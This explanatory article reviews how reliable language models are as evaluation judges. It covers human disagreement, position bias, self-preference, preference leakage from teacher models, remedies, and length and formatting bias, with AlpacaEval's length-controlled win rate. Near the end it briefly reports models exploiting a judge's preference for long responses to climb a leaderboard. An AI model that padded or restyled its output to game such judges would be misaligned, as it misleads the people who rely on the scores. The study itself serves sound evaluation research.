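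You can't tell from the final votes how often this happens. Suppose 60 people say a text is toxic and 40 say it isn't. They may all be sure of their answers, or they may all think either answer is reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that you can recover people's views from their votes only if the task tells them what to do when more than one answer seems right, for instance by offering a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie". Otherwise you have to ask at least some people for every answer they would accept.

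Eight commercial models served as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They handled uncertainty very differently. When a judge called a summary not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single answers, and Mistral Small ranked seventh of the eight. But when measured against all the answers people might accept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

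The human judgments in that result are partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only single answers, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other answers people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions based on the model judges. The experiment shows that the usual way of choosing a judge can go badly wrong, but not how often it does.

However, their argument explains the MT-bench results well. In the 24% of comparisons where only one side declared a tie, GPT-4 and the person may often have agreed that the responses were close and differed only in whether they were willing to pick one anyway.

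#### Twenty-five opinions of the same response

Three or four votes are too few to tell whether people disagree about a response. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each response. They took 50 open-ended requests from real users and had people rate 15 responses to each from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. People also compared ten pairs of responses to each request, which gave 12,500 judgments of which response they preferred and how strongly.

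People often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. Models' scores matched the average human rating least closely where people disagreed most. For example, scores based on how well Llama-3.1-70B predicted each response correlated with the human average at 0.37 over all 750 responses, but at only 0.19 over the 123 that people disagreed about most. Correlations for reward models and model judges also fell on disputed responses, and on responses similar in quality to one another.

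Jiang and colleagues see this as a failure to recognise that different responses can be equally good. They may be right, but some of the drop is statistical. Keeping only responses with similar average ratings leaves little variation to predict, which lowers any judge's correlation. Responses that split opinion also tend to have middling averages, and those averages are less precise. A fairer test would measure how well ratings from half of the people predict ratings from the other half on the same responses.

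The 25 votes also don't prove that people have different tastes. A split of 13 to 12 could come from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, or from 25 people who don't much care. To tell which, you would need the same people to judge the same pair again later, because people with real preferences would mostly repeat their vote.

The paper is better known for its claim that different models write very similar responses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the paper's evidence doesn't establish this claim, but its criticism doesn't concern the human ratings.

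### Judges in 2026

Newer judges still have this problem. Four studies show that how well they agree with people depends heavily on what they have to decide. GPT-5.6 Sol checked factual responses against set criteria in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026). The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) decided whether a response showed a particular fault described in a rubric. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 rate from 1 to 5 how strongly a response endorsed a restriction. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas, with ties allowed.

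| Study | Judge and a person agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | 90–93% | Not given |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 87% | 89% |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | 80% with one person, 62% with another | 56% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 64% and 65% | 44% |

The samples are small, and the 44% could plausibly be anything from 30% to 58%. But the results show clearly enough that judges match people closely when there are definite criteria to apply, and much less closely when they have to say which of two ideas is better. As on MT-bench, most of the disagreements about research ideas involved ties. The two people picked opposite winners only 10% of the time, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and a person. In the human rights study, the two people's ratings were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

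GPT-5.6 Sol's 64% is also no higher than GPT-4's 66% on MT-bench in 2023. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but if the main obstacle is disagreement among people, scores should plateau like this, because even a better judge can't agree with two people who prefer different answers.

Other studies also found judges and people at much the same level. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three people and three models rate the stance of 200 responses, and the average correlation was 0.77 between people and 0.79 between models. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

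κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the judge and a human expert labelled what happened to a claim after a user disputed it, their kappa was 0.52. Two experts had a kappa of only 0.54 with each other, so the labels themselves are evidently hard to apply.

Model judges often agree with one another more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the two models gave the same verdict 82% of the time, almost twice as often as the two people. As in the audits of HH-RLHF, the models may share biases that people don't, so asking a second model may add less information than asking another person.

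A judge may give the same verdicts as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asked people and models for ethical judgments and the moral grounds behind them. Most models closely followed the majority's verdicts, and leading models agreed with each other 91% of the time, compared with 88% for people. But the models relied on different moral grounds than people did. Agreement on one set of questions is therefore only limited evidence that a judge will agree with people on other kinds of request, where those grounds may lead to different verdicts.

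## How far do answer order and the choice of judge change the result?

Answer order and the choice of judge can each change the winner of a close contest. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT in 2023, Vicuna won 51% of the time when its response came first and 24% when it came second. Order affects the best judges of 2026 much less, though others still strongly favor one position. Replacing the judge can matter just as much, especially if one of the tested models was trained on the judge's responses.

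### Swapping the responses

Researchers measure position bias by swapping the two responses and counting how often the judge still picks the same one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, did this for the 80 Vicuna questions, using the Vicuna Team's own prompt:

| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Win rate with Vicuna first | Win rate with Vicuna second | Verdicts that changed |
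|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions with the answers in one order and on only two with the order reversed. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment.

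GPT-4 changed its verdict much less often when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca, which was clearly weaker. Four verdicts still changed when the answers were swapped, but they cancelled out, so Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in both positions. It's therefore worth counting changed verdicts as well as comparing win rates.

Zheng and colleagues made the test harder by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar responses. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. When the verdicts were inconsistent, all three judges mostly favoured the first response. Renaming the two assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, so it had partly been favouring the name "Assistant A".

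In the other experiment, GPT-3.5 (there called ChatGPT) had strongly favoured the second response. The two experiments used different prompts and pairs of responses, so a judge's bias in one test may not reliably predict its bias in another.

Vicuna's developers now advise against their original method because it doesn't address position bias and its questions are relatively easy. They give these reasons in LMSYS's *vicuna-blog-eval* (2023), which archives the code for the method.

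### What the ordering rule can fix

Imagine a judge that always picks the first response without reading either. The tested model's win rate then depends entirely on the ordering rule:

| Ordering rule | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Tested model always first | 100% |
| Tested model always second | 0% |
| Random order for each question | About 50% |
| Both orders, counting a disagreement as a tie | Exactly 50% |
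| Both orders, discarding disagreements | None, because no verdicts remain |

This judge hasn't compared the two models at all, so a win rate of 50% isn't evidence that they are equally good. With random order and only 80 questions, chance alone would often move the win rate by several points, and about one time in 20 the rate would fall outside 39% to 61%.

Real judges are better than this. Suppose a judge picks the first response regardless of content on a share b of the questions, and decides the rest on merit. If the tested model would win a share w on merit, its expected win rate with random order is

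(1 − b)w + b/2.

With b = 0.4 and w = 0.7, this is 62%. Random order stops the bias from favouring either model, but it also pulls the win rate towards 50%, which makes good and bad models look more alike. In practice the distortion may be smaller, because order mostly decides close contests, where 50% is roughly the right answer. Individual verdicts are still unreliable. In this example one in five is wrong, which matters if you want to know which questions a model handles badly.

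Judging every pair in both orders gives the same 62% on average, but with 80 questions it reduces the standard error, a measure of the typical error due to chance, from 5.4 points to 4.1. The second round of judgments doubles the cost, though, and spending the same money on 80 new questions, with the answers in random order, would reduce the error slightly more, to 3.8 points. So judging in both orders is most useful when the question set is small and fixed, as it is for Vicuna-bench.

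### Position bias in newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-bench comparisons, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from this by 0.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Larger and newer models tended to show less position bias, but with clear exceptions.

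The two most biased judges were also among the most repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95 when they judged the same pairs again. A judge can be both biased and repeatable, since one that always picks the first response would be perfectly repeatable.

The distance from 50% can be small even when many verdicts depend on the order, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where judges had to name a winner, swapping the order of two summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. GPT-OSS-120b's distance from 50% on MT-bench was only 3.7 points.

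A judge's position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from even on MT-bench, but it strongly favoured the second response in *BayesJudge* (2026), another study of summaries. Of the 908 cases in which the order affected its judgment, it chose the second position both times in 794 and the first position both times in one. Anyone using a model as a judge should therefore test it on their own task with their own prompt.

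#### JudgeBiasBench

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests for 12 biases. They take pairs of responses for which people have already chosen the better one, change something that shouldn't matter, and measure how many of the judge's correct verdicts become wrong. To test for position bias, they put the better response first in 500 pairs and then move it to second place. To test for a "bandwagon" effect, they tell the judge that most people prefer the worse response.

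| Judge | Correct verdicts lost after swapping | Lost after the false majority claim | Lost across all 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 9.6% | 19.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 25.4% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 21.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.8% | 43.6% | 35.2% |

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. The three strongest lost fewer than a tenth of their correct verdicts when the answer order was swapped, but the other changes still affected them.

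The position test detects only a bias towards the first response. It puts the better response first, then moves it to second place. A judge with Claude Haiku 4.5's bias towards the second response would keep its correct verdicts after the swap, and could therefore get an excellent score. The starting order also raises the initial accuracy of judges that favour the first response. Qwen3-8B judged 86% of these pairs correctly before the swap, compared with 76% of pairs across the whole benchmark.

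Some of the other tests are hard to interpret. To look for racial bias, Zhou and colleagues added a statement of racial identity, such as "I am black", to the start of the better response, and o4-mini lost 25.5% of its correct verdicts. That could be prejudice, but since only the better response got the extra sentence, the judge may have been marking it down for an irrelevant opening.

### Do judges favour their own responses?

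JudgeBiasBench doesn't cover self-preference, which is harder to measure because a model that prefers its own response may be right. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. However, both models also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers couldn't tell whether self-preference was real.

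Looking only at cases where the judge's own response is worse gives a better test of self-preference, but the judge may still pick that response because it can't tell good from bad on that question. Similarly, a student who gets a sum wrong will probably accept the same wrong answer from a classmate.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They take questions on which the judge's response lost to an opponent's, according to neutral models, and measure the probability that the judge votes for its own losing response. Then they replace that response with another model's response that also lost to the same opponent, and measure again. Only the difference counts as self-preference. Some of their results for AlpacaEval were:

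| Judge | Probability of voting for its own losing response | Difference from another model's losing response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

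The smallest Qwen model looks the most biased in the middle column because its choices were random. With the control, self-preference appears only in the larger models. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the same control to four earlier studies, only 51% of the results remained statistically significant.

The control isn't perfect, because a losing response can be slightly worse than the winner or much worse. A 32-billion-parameter model's losing responses may well be better than the losing responses that replaced them, in which case the model would be correct to prefer its own when judging. This could explain some of the increase with size.

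#### Would hiding the names help?

The evidence is mixed on whether hiding who wrote a response stops judges from favouring their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written responses, which removed writing style as a clue. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

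But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer unexpectedly reduced this bias, but only by about 8%.

So labels can influence a judge, but hiding them doesn't seem to be enough when the judge is reading ordinary prose. One possible reason is that judges prefer text with low *perplexity*, meaning text that the judge itself finds predictable, as Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it. A model may also repeat its mistakes when it judges. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is the right treatment, it will recommend the drug as a respondent and approve of the recommendation as a judge. This raises the model's score just as a preference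 for its own writing would.

### When the judge has taught the model

Many developers train a new model on responses written by a stronger one. If the stronger model then acts as the judge, it may favour its student for having picked up its habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this effect its name and tested it as follows:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts.
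2. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each teacher's responses.
3. The teachers then judged comparisons between the students.

Li and colleagues calculated a leakage score for each pair of students. For each student, they subtracted its average win rate under the two teachers from its win rate under its own teacher, then divided the difference by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. For example, if each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the winner depends on the judge. Each student's average is 50%, so the leakage score is 10/50, or 20%.

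On AlpacaEval 2, with copies of Mistral-7B as the students, the score was 18.4% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 19.8% for Llama and Gemini, but only 1.4% for GPT-4o and Llama. Copies of a larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. A judge doesn't always favour its student more than another judge would, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama prefer similar answers. The score only compares the two judges with each other, so it can't show which is right.

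The effect weakened as the judge and the teacher became less closely related. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the score for Mistral models taught by GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% when the teachers were the judges. It fell to 8.9% with judges from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with older related models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The judges recognised their students' responses at a rate close to random guessing. But a small classifier trained for the purpose told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces. When the researchers had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the favouritism comes from shared style.

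There is less evidence that preference leakage has distorted public leaderboards. Li and colleagues treated Vicuna as a student of GPT-4 and found that three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, where a version of GPT-4 judges, than on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. But a difference of one or two places for three models could easily arise because the two leaderboards use different questions.

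### Replacing the judge

Switching judges can change the results even if the new judge has no connection with the tested models and sees every pair in both orders. In Wang and colleagues' results, averaged over the two orders, Vicuna beat Alpaca 92.5% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge but only 64% with ChatGPT. Vicuna did slightly better against ChatGPT when ChatGPT was the judge (43%) than when GPT-4 was (38%), so this comparison shows no sign that ChatGPT favored its own answers.

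Researchers can't always keep the same judge. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available when Li and colleagues ran their rewriting experiment, so they had to use Gemini 2.0. Providers may also update a model without changing its name. A leaderboard that changes its judge should therefore rejudge the old responses before comparing new models with old ones.

There is also no single ranking of judges to consult when choosing a replacement. In Norman and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 at matching human verdicts on MT-bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. Most of the judges had similar scores on MT-bench, so a high rank there means little.

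### Which remedies work?

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies on the comparison between Vicuna and ChatGPT. Three of the researchers judged the 80 pairs of answers, and their majority verdict served as the standard.

| Method with GPT-4 as the judge | Matches the majority | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then an explanation | 52.7% | $2.00 |
| Explanation first, then scores | 56.5% | $2.00 |
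| Explanation first, average of six attempts in one order | 60.9% | $6.38 |
| Explanation first, three attempts in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 |
| The same, with people judging the 20% of pairs on which GPT-4 was least consistent | 73.8% | $23.10 |
| One person judging everything | 71.7% | $30.00 |

Asking for the explanation first helped a little at no extra cost. When GPT-4 was already making six attempts, using both answer orders added only 1.6 points, or about one question. Part of the large gain from human help is automatic, because the human majority verdict on those 16 pairs seems to be the same verdict used as the standard.

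Zheng and colleagues put three examples of good judgments in the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each judgment cost four times as much. They didn't adopt this method, since a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine methods on judges from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often four of the methods matched human verdicts on 400 MT-bench comparisons, including ties. "Combined" means judging in both orders with a prompt that requires step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria.

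| Judge | Simple prompt | Both orders | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The combined method needs two calls to the judge. It improved three of the five judges by 4.5 to 11.5 points and made no clear difference to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the best overall result for about $0.001 per comparison, a fifteenth of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method.

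When GPT-4o judged real MT-bench pairs in both orders and disagreements were treated as ties, its number of ties rose from 14 to 83, so order evidently decided many of its verdicts. Soumik describes position bias as negligible in all five judges, but tested this by showing them two identical responses, for which a tie is the obvious verdict.

On another benchmark, LLMBar, judging in both orders seemed to make the judges worse. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. The likely reason is that one response in LLMBar is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake. In MT-bench, people declared a tie in 24% of comparisons, so extra ties are often correct. If a judge picks the right response in one order and the wrong one in the other, a single judgment would be right about half the time, but judging in both orders gives a tie, which earns no credit.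 If ties earned half a point, as in a win rate, most of the drop should disappear. Judging in both orders is therefore still sensible for comparing two models, but less so if you need a definite verdict on each pair of responses.

Developers can also train the judge itself. Zhou and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs in which the worse response had a misleadingly appealing feature, such as a confident tone. Across the 12 tests, the share of its correct verdicts that it lost fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. Similar training without those examples reduced the share only to 20.7%. The judge's accuracy on unaltered pairs hardly changed, at 72.1%, but its accuracy on altered pairs was higher, at 77.4%, although the alterations were supposed to be irrelevant. The judge may have learned that confident or flattering responses are usually worse, which would be a bias in the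 opposite direction.

Simple instructions don't seem to fix preference leakage. Li and colleagues selected comparisons that people had judged and that involved a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the student than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 after a change to the prompt, 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning and 18.7 after paraphrasing the responses. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. Choosing a judge unrelated to any of the tested models' teachers would be simpler, but developers often don't disclose what they trained on.

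## Do longer or better-formatted responses win whatever they say?

Longer and better-formatted responses often beat shorter or plainer ones of equal quality, though content still matters. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval 2 score could range from 23% to 64% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or detailed. Some newer judges, but not all, still favour padding, and several reward neat formatting much more than people seem to.

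### How often the longer response wins

*AlpacaEval* measured how often judges pick the longer response when the two differ by more than 30 characters, and how often they pick a response with a list when the other has none.

| Judge | Picks the longer response | Picks the response with a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68% | 69% |
| People | 64% | 61% |
| Claude | 62% | 58% |

On this evidence, GPT-4 chooses longer responses only slightly more often than people do, and Claude may choose them less often. (Another table in the same documentation lists 66% for Claude.) The wording of the prompt also matters. GPT-4 chose the longer response 74% of the time with the Vicuna Team's prompt, but 60% with AlpacaFarm's.

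People may have good reason to prefer longer responses, which often contain more information. Someone who asks what to do in Okinawa in early April will probably get more from six suggestions than from two. But the developers suspected that the way they collected votes partly explained the human figures, because their crowdworkers also seemed to care more about style than accuracy. A crowdworker doesn't need the advice, and can reward a response for looking thorough without reading all of it.

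These figures can't separate the two explanations, and neither can the fact that a rule that always picks the longer response agrees with people almost as often as a crowdworker does. Separating them requires pairs in which the longer response adds nothing to the content of the shorter one.

### Padding or content?

Soumik made 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge was supposed to call these a tie. Other pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the code that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge picked the longer or markdown version than its counterpart.

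| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |

Three judges clearly favoured the longer version. The other two were close to neutral, since 12 points is only six pairs out of 50. In another 25 pairs, the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges picked the complete response at least 88% of the time. They can evidently detect missing content, although an abrupt ending is easy to spot.

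Norman and colleagues got a very different result. For each of their 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length on MT-bench was practically zero (below 0.011). They used only one set of judging instructions, a limit they stress. Correlations this low are a little odd, because better responses to real questions tend to be somewhat longer, so even a judge with no length bias should show some correlation. Soumik's pairs are few, but they test more directly whether padding alone can win.

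Reward models can also be biased toward shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on school mathematics problems. Four were more accurate when the correct solution was the concise one. The largest gap was for a Llama model from AllenAI, which got 81% right when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose.

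*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives the most direct defence of longer responses. It divides a response's appeal into "desirability", which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the paper argues that longer responses win mainly because they have more information mass.

This is plausible, but the study measures information as conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the question. Useful facts are hard to predict, but irrelevant details can be too. One of the study's prompts asks for "a verbose response filled with trivial information", and the result could easily have a high information mass. The finding therefore doesn't show that the extra information was useful.

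### Training on the longest examples

If judges reward length, a developer could try to raise a model's score by training it on long examples. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca's 52,000. They compared it with the same model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had carefully selected or written. On 1,030 instructions from five sets, including Vicuna and Koala, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on long examples 46% of the time and the LIMA-trained model 28%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored most of the long examples only 3.5 out of 5, too low to pass the AlpaGasus filter.

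This looks like a clear case of length bias, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it isn't, for several reasons:

- The model trained on LIMA wrote responses of about the same length and still lost.
- In a version with Mistral-7B, they used prompts to even out the lengths. The model trained on long examples averaged 184 tokens and the one trained on all 52,000 examples averaged 197. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both still preferred the former.
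- People preferred the model trained on long examples to the one trained on all 52,000 in 71% of 425 comparisons, with instructions to ignore length.
- The model did about as well as its rivals on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, apart from the one trained on LIMA, which did better.

The second point is the strongest, because people may not be able to ignore length even when told to. Long examples seem to teach a model something besides writing more.

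The AlpacaEval 2 results point the same way. Training Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest examples instead of all 52,000 raised the average length of its responses from 586 to 1,810, but its win rate rose only from 2.7% to 3.2%. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the 1,000 examples, with a prompt that told it to keep the same content and suggested changes such as adding bullet points or adjusting the level of detail. A model trained on the rewritten examples won 6.0% of the time, with slightly shorter responses (1,732). Presentation apparently mattered more than length here, but GPT-3.5 Turbo may have improved the examples in other ways, or given them a style that a judge from the same company rates highly.

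### Formatting and tone

The preference for markdown that Soumik found is harder to defend than a preference for length, because the two versions had the same content. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On those pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The sample is too small to establish what readers in general prefer, but most of the gaps between the two people and the model judges are large. Whether formatting helps also depends on the request. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, but headings and bullet points would be strange in a letter of condolence.

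In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model with an early version of GPT-4. They had the judge give an overall verdict and separate ones on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, then correlated models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

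The figure for style doesn't prove that style determined the overall verdict. The same judge gave both verdicts in a single response, and it may rate an answer's style highly because it prefers that answer overall.

Feuer and colleagues also got better evidence by altering the top model's responses and measuring how much its score fell. Rewriting the responses in repetitive, bland language lowered the score by 8%. Compressing them as much as possible lowered it by 63%, even though GPT-4o mini, which did the rewriting, had instructions not to change or remove any factual claims. An obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%, while changing one important fact in each response lowered it by only 13%.

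These changes aren't equally severe, so the percentages don't show how heavily the judge weighted each quality. Most users would dislike an obnoxious assistant, and extreme compression can make a response hard to follow. Still, if most of the factual claims survived, 63% is a heavy penalty for brevity. That penalty would also help explain how a model with eight billion parameters could outrank GPT-4 on this test. Feuer and colleagues describe the smaller model's responses as verbose, didactic and blandly polite.

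### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people, like the judge, tended to prefer longer responses. But after AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models proved able to exploit the judge's preference much more than they probably could a human's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* what the win rate would be if the tested model's responses were as long as the baseline's.

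They first fit a *logistic regression*, a formula that predicts the probability of a win from several terms. For each instruction x, the probability that the judge prefers the tested model m to the baseline b is

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = model term + length term + instruction term.

This is the same curve that turns differences in reward into probabilities. The three terms are:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b, the difference in general quality between the two models.
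- **Length:** φ × tanh(D/s), where D is the length of the tested model's response minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The number φ shows how strongly length affects this model's results.
- **Instruction:** (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ values allow that difficulty to affect the two models differently.

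The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the fifth. If φ is 1.05 and a response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8. Doubling the difference raises the term only to 1.01.

Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. Then z is 1.0, which gives a 73% chance of winning. The second step sets the length term to zero, which lowers z to 0.2 and the chance of winning to 55%. The *length-controlled win rate* is the average of these corrected probabilities over all 805 instructions.

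The formula keeps the useful properties of an ordinary win rate. If two models swap places, every term changes sign, so their win rates still add up to 100%. A model compared with itself gets 50%. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, from all the models, and then fit the other numbers for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

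The correction had large effects on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length in characters | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | None |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral model | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | Down 8 |

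Before the correction, the Mistral model had twice GPT-4's win rate. Short responses may also explain why GPT-4 scored so far below 26% on AlpacaEval 2, the win rate predicted from its results on the first version. The corrected figure is closer to that prediction.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (AlpacaEval's documentation gives the earlier figure as both 0.93 and 0.94, and the paper gives 0.94). Only 38 models appeared on both leaderboards, and the improvement fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may like long responses too, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that a ranking is free of length bias. But if the voters had liked length as much as the judge did, removing its effect should have lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that the judge favored length more than the voters did.

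### Can length be removed without removing content?

The regression doesn't show why longer responses win. If a judge credits every useful suggestion and ignores length, longer responses will still win more often because they usually contain more suggestions, and φ will be positive. Setting the length term to zero then removes credit the responses deserved.

Dubois and colleagues' main experiment shows the difficulty. They told several models to be as concise as possible while still including all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. The table gives the ordinary win rates, with the length-controlled ones in brackets:

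| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% (41.9%) | 50.0% (50.0%) | 64.3% (51.6%) |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4% (21.6%) | 15.8% (30.2%) | 23.2% (33.8%) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% (18.2%) | 15.7% (25.3%) | 24.4% (30.3%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% (23.0%) | 18.3% (23.7%) | 24.6% (23.2%) |

The correction makes it harder to raise a model's score by asking it to write more. Mixtral's corrected score hardly changes when it is asked for more detail, which is ideal if the added detail was padding but unfair if it was useful. Claude 2.1's still rises from 18% to 30%, which may be because some length bias survived the correction or because the detailed responses were better.

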